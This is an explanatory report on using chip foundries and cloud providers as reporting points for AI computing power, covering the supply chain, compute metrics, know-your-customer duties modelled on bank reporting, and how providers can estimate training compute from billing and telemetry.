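# Cloud Providers and Chip Foundries as Reporting Points for AI Computing Power

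## How AI computing power is made, rented and counted

AI computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of specialised chips to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. Very few companies can make these chips, and not many more own them in large numbers. Some of the best-known AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own hardly any and rent what they need. Governments that want to know who is building advanced AI have therefore turned to the companies that make and rent out the chips. The United States has written reporting rules for foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs, and a November 2026 rule on remote access to advanced chips. A reporting node is a company that must tell a government about its customers, orders or usage. The useful information it can provide depends on its place in the supply chain.

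### One chip, from design to rental

Nvidia, a chip designer, draws up the circuits for its Blackwell chips and orders the manufacturing from another company. It has records of the chips' full specification, the size of each order and who bought the finished chips.

The order goes to a foundry, in this case Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which prints the design onto wafers, discs of silicon 12 inches across. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that such a wafer costs roughly $16,000 to $20,000. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the bare rectangles of silicon that do the computing. The foundry's books record the manufacturing process and number of wafers for each customer.

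Testing the wafers and cutting them into dies takes one to four weeks. A packaging and test company (OSAT) then turns the dies into working chips. It records how many dies it receives, how many good chips it ships and where it ships them. For leading AI chips, TSMC itself controls the critical packaging step, using a technique called chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, CoWoS places the die and stacks of fast memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight more weeks.

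A server maker then builds the chips into complete machines and records which buyer received each one. Chip sellers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. That customer can be the server maker, so a chip designer's sales ledger may never name the company that will run the chips.

Suppose the machines end up with CoreWeave, a "neocloud", or cloud provider that specialises in AI chips. The operator of the data centre knows where each machine is and how much power it draws. Installation used to take CoreWeave about three months, but by late 2025 the company said it took weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). CoreWeave can then rent the machines to a customer, for example OpenAI, as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer gets raw computing, storage and networking and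 runs its own software on them. The provider has records of the account, the payments and the hours of chip time, but only the customer has files that explicitly show what the chips were working on.

Real chains are often more complicated. Microsoft rents some capacity from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so a neocloud's invoice may name Microsoft but no one further down the chain. Companies also create these records at different times. A wafer leaves the foundry around ten weeks before the designer sells the finished chip, and if installation is slow, more than five months can pass before anyone uses it.

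### Few makers, few owners

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, against 6.4% for Samsung and 5% for SMIC, China's largest foundry. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) puts TSMC's share at 72.5% in the second quarter, within a point of Counterpoint's figure for that quarter. Both firms count all foundry revenue, including revenue from the older processes used for display drivers and power-management chips, so these figures probably understate TSMC's share of leading-edge production. For processes of 5 nanometres and below, which matter for AI, Epoch AI assumes in its modelling that TSMC has a 90% share, with a range of 85% to 95%. It bases this assumption on analysts' estimates, some of which may include older 7-nanometre capacity. The other critical parts also come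 from very few companies. TSMC essentially controls CoWoS capacity, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the three main makers of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits beside the die.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. AI chips are therefore much easier to identify at the packaging stage, where an order is very likely to be for them, than at the wafer stage, where it could easily be for phone processors.

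Ownership of AI chips is concentrated, though less so than their manufacture. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the largest US "hyperscalers", together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, both of which export-control agencies would especially want to know about. Meta, with roughly a tenth of the world total, has no cloud business. The other four rent to outsiders and own around 60%, although they keep a good part of that for their own use.

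An AI chip's owner and its user may be different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use by five leading developers in December 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from the generation before Blackwell.

| Developer | Estimated use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
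| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Parent company, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |

A duty that applies only when a provider serves an outside customer would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but miss most of what Google DeepMind does. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating a company that supplies computing to its own AI division as a compute provider, so that companies can't avoid the duty by labelling work internal.

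A data centre and its operator can also fall under the jurisdiction of different governments. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and finds that US companies operated 48% of them by investment value. This figure is rough because the study used investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity, stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Still, it shows that a rule for US cloud companies can reach well beyond US territory, and that a foreign government may request records about machines located in the host country.

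### Counting chips and counting work

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition of two numbers that a computer stores in a form with a movable decimal point. The total number of FLOP is the usual measure of the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model. From the hardware side the sum is

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × seconds × utilisation

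where utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, given that they spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 peaks at just under 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days at 40% utilisation perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

Cloud providers already hold most of the data needed to calculate total operations. They bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours can be converted into operations (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). Utilisation, the share of the chips' peak speed actually used, is less certain. Estimates between 30% and 50% give totals from 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^25 operations for the same 10,000 chips.

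US export controls use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which rates the chip itself:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. On 16-bit numbers it runs at half the speed and gets the same score. Weighting by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. If a chip's score differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips, so a thousand H100s have an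 aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

Epoch AI's H100-equivalent is similar to TPP but simpler. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so one million TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

TPP and H100-equivalents measure how much computing a set of chips could do at full speed, while a FLOP total measures how much was done over a period. At equal utilisation, ten thousand H100s running for 90 days do the same amount of work as thirty thousand running for 30 days, though the larger group has three times the capacity. Records from foundries and chip sellers show capacity, but a company can be among the world's heaviest users without ever buying a chip, and its use would appear in cloud bills instead.

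Cumulative sales can overstate the computing power in use, because some of the chips sold may not be installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that between 12 and 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes.

Egan and Heim base a policy argument on the same distinction. Once a chip has been exported, the exporting government cannot recall it or control how its owner uses it. A provider that rents out computing power keeps the hardware, sees how much each customer uses, and can cut off access.

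### Know-your-customer checks and the duties around them

Know-your-customer (KYC) duties come from banking. Before opening an account, a bank has to establish who the customer is and verify this with documents or other independent evidence. If the customer is a company, the bank has to look for the people who own or control it; a US rule adopted in 2016 set the ownership threshold at 25%. The bank also has to understand what the account is for and watch for transactions that don't fit that purpose. Heim and colleagues, who argue that cloud providers could play a similar role, note that international anti-money-laundering standards also require banks to keep records and act against illicit flows.

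People often use "KYC" ("know your customer") to cover keeping records, checking customers, reporting to governments and refusing service, which causes problems when the idea is applied to cloud providers. Suppose an unknown company rents 20,000 chips for three months. Keeping records means the provider stores the company's name, invoices and usage figures so that an investigator can consult them later. Checking the customer means finding out whether the name is genuine, who owns or controls the company and what it wants the chips for. Reporting means sending some of this information to a government, on a fixed schedule or when usage passes a threshold. Refusing service means turning the company away or cutting it off partway through the rental.

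Keeping records, checking customers, reporting to the government and refusing service are separate steps, and a provider can take one without the others. Cloud providers already keep billing records for their own use, and can do so without showing them to officials. A provider can check a customer carefully without telling anyone what it finds. Reporting a customer doesn't stop it from using the chips. If a provider refuses a customer without reporting the refusal, the government learns nothing and the customer may go to another provider.

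Heim and colleagues also list record keeping, verification and enforcement as distinct roles for a provider, and they add security, which means protecting models and data from theft and attack. They treat reporting as related but separate, and dependent on what the law requires.

### Why watch computing power at all

Building a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so they cost almost nothing to copy, and an engineer who changes jobs can take an algorithm with her in memory. Computing power on the scale of the leading models requires buildings with tens of thousands of chips, and its use is metered and billed. Egan and Heim add that more training computation has typically produced a more capable model, so the heaviest users are a reasonable first guess at who is developing the most advanced models. They wrote in 2023 that the computation used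 in training had grown 55-million-fold since 2010. A provider can also identify heavy use from figures it already has, without reading anyone's data.

The usual objection to a fixed reporting threshold is that developers keep finding better methods, so the same result takes less computation over time. Suppose the computation needed for a given result halves every year, and a government requires reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP. After three years, a developer can match a model that once required 10^26 FLOP with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, without triggering a report. Egan and Heim accept this point and want the government to reassess the threshold periodically. Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves helps, but each reduction covers more customers, many of whom will be doing nothing of interest.

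This objection is strong against any fixed threshold meant to catch every dangerous model, but much weaker against the more modest aim of identifying the largest users, because their use has also been growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.

However, heavy use is an ambiguous sign. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers in the table probably account for less than half of the AI computing power in operation. Much of the rest is used for work such as choosing advertisements and ranking posts. Even a correct total for a known AI developer does not show how that computing was used. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference (running finished models for users), and in 2024 most of its research computing went to experiments rather than the final training runs that a FLOP threshold is meant to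 catch.

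## What information a government would use

A report is worth collecting if an official would act differently after reading it. Governments and researchers mostly have four uses in mind for these reports. They want to enforce export controls, react early to a very large training run, trace a customer after misuse or a security incident, and check a declaration that a developer or country has made under a law or treaty. Each use requires different facts at different times.

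### Four decisions and the facts behind them

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls. Whether it allows a sale or rental depends mostly on who the customer is and who ultimately owns it. A Singapore software company's rental of 5,000 advanced chips, for example, may need a licence if the company's parent is headquartered in Beijing. BIS also needs to know the type of chip, because the controls cover only chips above a certain performance, and where the chips are, because a buyer can ship them on to another country. It needs these facts before the chips leave or the rental starts.

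A customer's ownership is the hardest of these details to establish. Egan and Heim thought cloud providers could get this information fairly easily, since companies have already given it to their banks. In 2023 they also expected a new federal register of company owners to help expose shell companies. But in August 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects reports from banks, permanently exempted US-formed companies from the register and said it would delete what they had filed, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimates that the exemption covers about 99% of the companies that once had to report. Foreign owners may also be able to avoid reporting by forming a company in the United States, according to the law firm Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes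 Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). A cloud provider therefore has to get the owner's name from the customer and check it against whatever other records it can find.

To learn of a large training run early, a government needs to know how many chips the customer will have, what type they are, whether they are connected in one cluster, and how long the customer will use them. For example, a developer training on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass a threshold of 10^26 FLOP after about 29 days. Egan and Heim suggest that providers set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. In this case, the warnings would come after roughly two weeks and 23 days, and the second would leave officials about six days to respond.

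The contract is a better source. Egan and Heim note that chips are scarce and orders of this size run to tens of millions of dollars, so customers usually negotiate them with a sales team in advance. A government could also set its trigger by the cluster's speed, which is known before training begins. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions proposals for a trigger at 10^20 operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. But a cluster of 25,000 H100s would stay well below that trigger and still reach 10^26 FLOP in just under four months. To get early notice of both fast and slow training runs, a government needs both the chip count and the rental period.

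After a cyberattack or a theft of model files, investigators may have a network address and a time, and want to identify the person behind the account. Chip counts are of little use for this. Investigators need the account holder's verified identity, payment details, dates of use and, if a reseller is involved, the name of the reseller's customer. The provider must have stored this information when the customer was active and be able to find it within hours or days, but need not have reported it to anyone beforehand. The customer may also be small. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some less advanced models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons, and that their scheme, built for very large users, would not cover them.

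A declaration is easier to check when there is no hurry. If a developer says it trained a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP at one site, an official can compare this months later with records of chip-hours, chip deliveries and the site's location, provided the records cover the whole period. Al Ramiah and colleagues want this kind of checking for an international agreement to limit training, and they compare it to a tax audit. One provider's records can prove that a declaration is too low but not that it is complete, because the developer may have used other providers or its own chips.

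| Decision | Facts that would change it | How fresh they must be | Who can supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing export controls | Identity and ultimate owner; chip type and number; location of chips and user; stated purpose, if a military may be the real user | Before shipment or the start of a rental, and again if the owner changes | Chip seller, server maker, cloud provider; ownership registers where they exist |
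| Early notice of a very large training run | Identity; number and type of connected chips; rental period; expected total FLOP; stated purpose | When the customer signs the contract, with updates during the run | Cloud provider; the developer itself if it owns the chips |
| Tracing a customer after an incident | Identity, including any customer behind a reseller; payment details; dates of use; machines used | Stored at the time of use, retrievable within hours or days | Cloud provider, reseller, bank |
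| Checking a declaration | Chip type and number; location; duration; total FLOP | Weeks or months later, covering the whole declared period | Cloud provider, data-centre operator, chip seller, foundry |

A customer's stated purpose is weak evidence by itself, because a provider can rarely confirm it. It becomes useful when it conflicts with other information. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a developer that uses far more computing power than its stated project requires.

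### Reports triggered by size and reports triggered by suspicion

US banks file two kinds of report under the Bank Secrecy Act. If a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must file a currency transaction report, however ordinary the customer. Banks must also generally file a suspicious activity report when they judge a transaction of $5,000 or more to be suspicious.

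A size threshold for computing power would work like the cash report. The provider wouldn't have to judge the customer, and an inspector could check the billing records to see whether the provider had reported everyone it should. But the government would receive many reports on lawful customers, with nothing to indicate which reports deserve attention. It would also get no report on anyone below the threshold, including a banned company that rents 500 chips under a false name.

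A provider that relies on suspicion can catch a company using false papers if it notices that they are false. This approach works badly against a customer with a plausible story and plenty of money, who may look like an especially valuable client. The provider also has a commercial reason not to investigate too closely.

Customers can evade a threshold by splitting their business into pieces, which bankers call structuring. Egan and Heim expect some AI developers to try it by dividing projects into smaller ones or using accounts at several providers. Developers want their chips in one cluster with fast connections, which limits how far they can split the work. A threshold can also create grounds for suspicion that would not otherwise exist, because customers may reveal themselves by trying to stay under it. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), law enforcement officials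 said that criminals who try to stay under the cash threshold behave in ways that make them easier to detect, and banks recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring in suspicious activity reports every year from 2019 to 2023.

To spot a split, someone has to see more than one piece of it. US banks are allowed to share information with each other for this purpose, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 (more than 65,000) mentioned such sharing. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to share information too, but warn that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

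One proposed scheme combines two triggers. A cloud provider would have to check any customer who passes a computing threshold and report any who fits a government-defined "high-risk" profile. The profile could include appearing on a US sanctions or export-control list, unclear funding, network addresses or large data flows in a country of concern, and a request for much more computing power than today's leading models need. The last item is a second size threshold, set so high that only a few companies could meet it.

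The Treasury temporarily lowers the reporting threshold for cash in places that raise suspicion. Since early 2025, it has issued a series of orders requiring money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses in certain border areas to report cash transactions well below the usual $10,000. The current order sets the threshold at $1,000, covers named postcodes in Texas and New Mexico, and expires in March 2027, as National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) explains. An export-control agency could also set a lower temporary threshold for a region or type of reseller that repeatedly appears in smuggling cases, without burdening every cloud customer.

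Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad tests of model ability to keep a computing threshold up to date as training methods improve, though they do not specify which ones. When a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation, regulators would lower the threshold.

### What bank reports have produced

Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or about 72,000 a day in total, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review* (2026). About 335,000 institutions and other filers submit at least one type of report.

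Investigators never open most of the cash reports. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million filed between 2014 and 2023. Some large agencies download the data and search it on their own systems. With those systems included, agencies accessed less than 3% of the ten years of reports during 2023. The share was only 7.6% even for the 2014 reports, which had been available longest.

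The access rate is a loose measure that can overstate or understate how much reports are used. One investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, while another can see the key details in a list of search results without leaving a record. Investigators type in a suspect's name to see what comes up, so a large database can be useful to them even if most of it never matches a search and the access rate is low. GAO estimated from a survey that 96% of law enforcement agencies with direct access had used cash reports over three years and that 47% searched them as standard practice in every case.

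However, the same survey suggests that much of the archive is replaceable. An estimated 90% of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently. The survey had a 60% response rate, so its figures are more trustworthy than those from FinCEN's own user surveys, which GAO noted had response rates of 2% to 10% between 2018 and 2022. In FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91% of users called the data valuable, but those who answered may mostly be people who already liked it.

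Suspicious activity reports and cash reports differ greatly in how often they start a case. In fiscal year 2025, 11.7% of new investigations by the criminal investigation arm of the US tax authority (IRS-CI) began with a bank report. Of these, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report, although banks file more than four times as many cash reports. Per report filed, suspicious activity reports started roughly forty times as many investigations. These figures come from one agency with a particular interest in money, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it.

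Higher thresholds would reduce the number of reports, but investigators would lose some useful ones. Doubling both thresholds would have removed 65% of banks' cash reports and 21% of their suspicious activity reports in 2018, according to a FinCEN analysis that GAO cited in 2020. Nearly half of the investigations IRS-CI opened in 2025 had a main subject with a cash report under $20,000, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Some of those subjects presumably had larger reports as well, and a report on file doesn't mean that the case depended on it, but the figure still gives some support to investigators who oppose higher thresholds.

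The costs fall mainly on banks. The data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions estimated that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, a figure that includes much more than reporting. At 11 institutions that GAO studied, checking customers' identities took 29% of compliance costs on average and reporting took 28%, according to RegReport's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020). Small banks had proportionally higher costs. If cloud providers had a similar split, dropping the reports but keeping the customer checks would save them only about 28% of their compliance costs.

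Banks also report too much because a missed report can bring a penalty, while a needless one usually takes only some staff time. Egan and Heim write that regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes today's "defensive filing" mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners. IRS-CI teams in large districts download thousands of suspicious activity reports each month and have to sort them quickly, and one of the agency's supervisors said that nothing stands out if everything is treated as important.

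As early as 1994, GAO's *Money Laundering* found that the sheer number of cash reports made them difficult, expensive and slow to analyse. The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972; adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Members of Congress cited the 5.4% figure when they asked FinCEN for higher thresholds in June 2026, according to Orrick (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House panel in September that the administration was moving to relax the requirements (Hill, 2026, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*). FinCEN (2026) has separately proposed judging banks' programmes by whether they give investigators useful information, rather than by technical compliance alone. A rule on computing power would become outdated much faster than one on cash.

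### Few customers and no defined crime

Cloud providers would send far fewer reports than banks, whose reports cover the millions of people who move $10,000 in cash. Egan and Heim proposed an initial threshold equal to the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models would have met in 2023. They expected most customers to fall far below the threshold, a few well above it and hardly any near it. The number of models above it has grown since, and a lower threshold would raise the number further. Still, an official could read every report if there were only a few hundred, so a 5.4% access rate would be hard to excuse.

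Small numbers also have a drawback, because a computing agency would have few confirmed cases from which to learn what a bad customer looks like. Bank investigators, by contrast, can compare a new case with thousands of old ones, and FinCEN uses past reports to publish warnings about particular schemes, from oil smuggling to deepfake fraud.

A bigger difference is that banks look for signs of a crime, such as money laundering or tax evasion, whereas training a very large model is generally legal. A provider asked to report "suspicious" training therefore has no offence to compare it with. Egan and Heim's profile gives providers some signs to look for, but several would also fit innocent customers. For example, a lawful start-up could match the profile because a director also holds a post at a Chinese university.

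The comparison with banks works better where the law defines a violation. A provider can recognise that renting controlled chips to a company barred from using them is an offence, and false ownership papers or payments from an unexplained third party are reasonable grounds for a report. Suspicion reports therefore make sense for export controls, whatever the customer's size. A size threshold works better for early notice of a training run, because the government wants to know about the run even if nothing is wrong with it. A vague duty to report suspicious training would probably become a size threshold anyway, since a nervous provider with 40 large customers would find it safest to report all 40.

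Tracing after an incident may not require regular reports. FinCEN already sends banks the names of people suspected of terrorism or money laundering, and the banks search their own records. In fiscal year 2025, it sent 1,065 requests covering 6,883 subjects to nearly 14,000 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses. The same method should be quicker with cloud providers because there are far fewer of them. It would leave most customers' records with the provider, but it works only if the provider kept good records and checked customers' names beforehand.

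### Who would read the reports

FinCEN's 2024 budget provided $229 million and 350 staff. If those staff read all the bank reports themselves, each would have about 75,000 to read a year. Instead, FinCEN keeps the reports in a database, which 464 federal, state and local agencies search. According to the IRS, IRS-CI also leads or takes part in review teams in 94 federal court districts, where investigators meet regularly to pick out promising reports and assign them. BIS probably could not count on a similar network, because few police forces ever need to know who rented AI chips, so it would have to read most of the reports itself.

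A small staff could be enough to check the reports. If 300 customers passed a threshold, providers reported on each of them every quarter, and each report took two days to check, the work would take 2,400 working days a year, or about 11 full-time analysts. If BIS lowered the threshold and ten times as many customers passed it, the work would take about 110 analysts. These estimates cover only routine checking, since complicated ownership cases would take far longer than two days.

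Finding people with the right skills may be harder than paying for them. The unit needs staff who can trace ownership through foreign company registers, often in Chinese, convert chip-hours into operations, and judge whether a cluster fits the project the customer described. It also needs people who can spot that two customers at different providers are the same company, and case officers with the authority to act before a six-day warning runs out. Egan and Heim, who want a new AI unit in the Commerce Department to work with BIS, FinCEN and the Defense Department, expect cloud providers to know much more about the technology than the officials who supervise them. They recommend bringing in outside researchers so that the industry doesn't end up writing its own rules. They also suggest spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers, because a provider can leave customers out of its reports.

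The form's design also affects the workload. Cash reports have an optional code for a customer's line of business, and filers left it blank or marked it unknown in about 63% of the reports that GAO examined. BIS should either require filers to report what a customer plans to do with its chips or leave that field off the form.

BIS would also need to record which reports changed a decision. Apart from IRS-CI, few law enforcement agencies track whether cash reports lead to cases or convictions, and GAO found in 2022 that the Justice Department's statistics on the use of bank reports were incomplete. Banks have asked for years to be told which of their reports helped. With a few hundred reports, BIS could tell each provider what happened to the ones it filed and drop questions if nobody used the answers.

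## What a cloud provider can see of a customer's work

A cloud provider already has billing records, and it monitors power, temperature and network traffic to keep its machines running. It can use this data to work out roughly how much computing a customer has used. It can often also make a good guess at whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, though researchers have mostly tested this on small numbers of chips.

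### Records that providers already keep

Heim and colleagues listed what providers know about their customers, drawing on privacy policies from large and small firms and on six interviews with providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Kind of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, billing address, payment details, network addresses, login times | Yes | Yes, with false details |
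| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Network layout, traffic between machines, power draw | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, by changing how the job runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some providers | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Job | Code, training data, settings, model weights | Normally no | Not applicable |

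Records of how many chips a customer orders are the hardest to fake. A customer that wants 20,000 chips has to order that many, and the provider knows how many it supplied. Names and payment details are much easier to fake, which is a problem for export controls, where the customer's identity matters most.

A cloud provider can also see how a customer's chips are networked, which an invoice does not show. A single tightly connected cluster of 10,000 chips is a stronger sign of training than the same number scattered in small groups.

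The provider lacks the job records partly because of its contracts. It owns the machines, and its staff could often open a customer's files. But providers promise not to look unless they have permission, need access to keep the cluster running or are under a legal order, and they typically audit their employees' access. The software that manages clusters doesn't supply the records either. Widely used tools such as Kubernetes treat a language-model job as a black box, according to *FlowMesh* (2025), which describes a system for running multi-stage AI jobs. A chatbot developer and a drug company training a model on genetic sequences could therefore rent identical clusters and leave almost identical records.

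### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

Heim and colleagues give a cloud provider four roles. As a securer, it protects the machines and the customer's model. As a record keeper, it stores usage data. As a verifier, it checks the customer and the customer's work. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

The paper rates record keeping as highly feasible, because providers already do it, and gives the same rating to closing a customer's account. Stopping a particular model is much harder, because the provider can't tell which model a machine is running without looking at the customer's code or data. The paper judges that a good provider and a careful customer can together keep out opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a government-backed hacking group.

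One argument for using cloud providers as verifiers is that they can find out the type and size of a job from data that isn't confidential, without opening any files, although customers may still object to the monitoring. Suppose a developer must notify the government before any training run above a threshold, and a customer tells its provider that it will train several small models instead. The provider can check whether the pattern of use fits that description. If the customer does plan a large run, the provider can ask for proof that the customer has notified the government before giving it access to the chips.

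The claim about size is well supported because it rests on billing data. For the claim about the type of job, the paper could cite only a few experiments in 2024, none on a cluster as large as those leading developers use.

### Working out how much computing a customer used

Compute accounting applies the earlier formula (chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds) to billing and usage records. Rearranged, the formula gives the number of chips that a run needs. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. (This is the "dense" figure, which leaves out a speed-up from skipping zeros that ordinary training doesn't use.) Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation therefore needs

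10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500 chips.

The answer changes a good deal with utilisation and with the number format, because an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers.

| Utilisation | H100s needed, 16-bit | H100s needed, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43,350 | 21,650 |
| 40% | 32,500 | 16,250 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 13,000 |

Heim and colleagues give a higher figure for the same 90-day run, around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. That doesn't fit the chip's 16-bit speed, which gives about 38,000 H100s when used in the formula.

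The provider knows the number of chips and the length of the rental almost exactly, but the customer decides how to use the chips. If the provider assumes 16-bit numbers and the customer works entirely in 8-bit ones, the provider's estimate of the computation will be half the true figure. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre notes that some training methods switch between formats during a run, so an estimate has to use the chip's peak speed for the format in each phase.

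EU rules suggest how accurate such an estimate needs to be. Models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP face extra duties, and the Commission accepts estimates based on hardware use with a margin of error of up to 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A cloud provider that assumes 40% utilisation would overestimate the total by a third if actual utilisation was 30%, and underestimate it by a fifth if it was 50%. Billing data alone is therefore roughly accurate enough, provided the number format is right.

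A developer can also estimate the total from the model itself. The usual rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a piece of text) in the training data. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the Commission's example of each method. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another took 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the Commission converts into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, implying a utilisation of about 49%. A cloud provider can do only the second calculation, since it normally doesn't know the model's size or how much text the customer trained it on.

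The Joint Research Centre compared the two methods using 23 estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. With that much uncertainty, a provider can't tell whether a customer is just above or just below a threshold, but it can easily distinguish a customer that used 10^26 FLOP from one that used 10^24.

A provider can improve on the billing estimate by measuring what the chips do. Chips have built-in counters for the instructions they carry out, and the provider may also be able to measure how fast data moves through their memory. Power draw is a rougher guide because, although a busy chip uses far more power than an idle one, power doesn't rise in proportion to the amount of useful work.

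Even a perfect measurement gives only a total for everything the customer did on those chips. The 32,500 H100s might have completed one run of 10^26 FLOP or ten runs of 10^25, or spent three months answering users' questions. The total is an upper limit on any single job on that provider's machines, but a customer can split a job across several providers. Regulators may also want a total that excludes some of the customer's work. The Joint Research Centre recommends leaving abandoned experiments out of a model's training total, but to the provider an abandoned experiment looks much like the run that produced the final model.

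Someone would also have to check the providers' figures. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest auditing how much computing capacity each provider has supplied to customers. They think such audits could begin within about a year, and rate them moderately effective and relatively invasive.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use the same chips in different ways. During inference, the model only runs forwards, turning input text into an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each of the model's weights, and then an optimiser update, which makes the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process part of the data and have to combine their results before the next step can begin.

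During training, chips alternate between calculating, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging data to combine their results, which draws less. In a typical large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. The same groups of chips communicate at every step, utilisation stays fairly constant and little data enters or leaves the cluster. A chatbot service, by contrast, constantly receives requests and sends out answers. The requests arrive at irregular times and the system keeps regrouping them, so its power draw varies irregularly.

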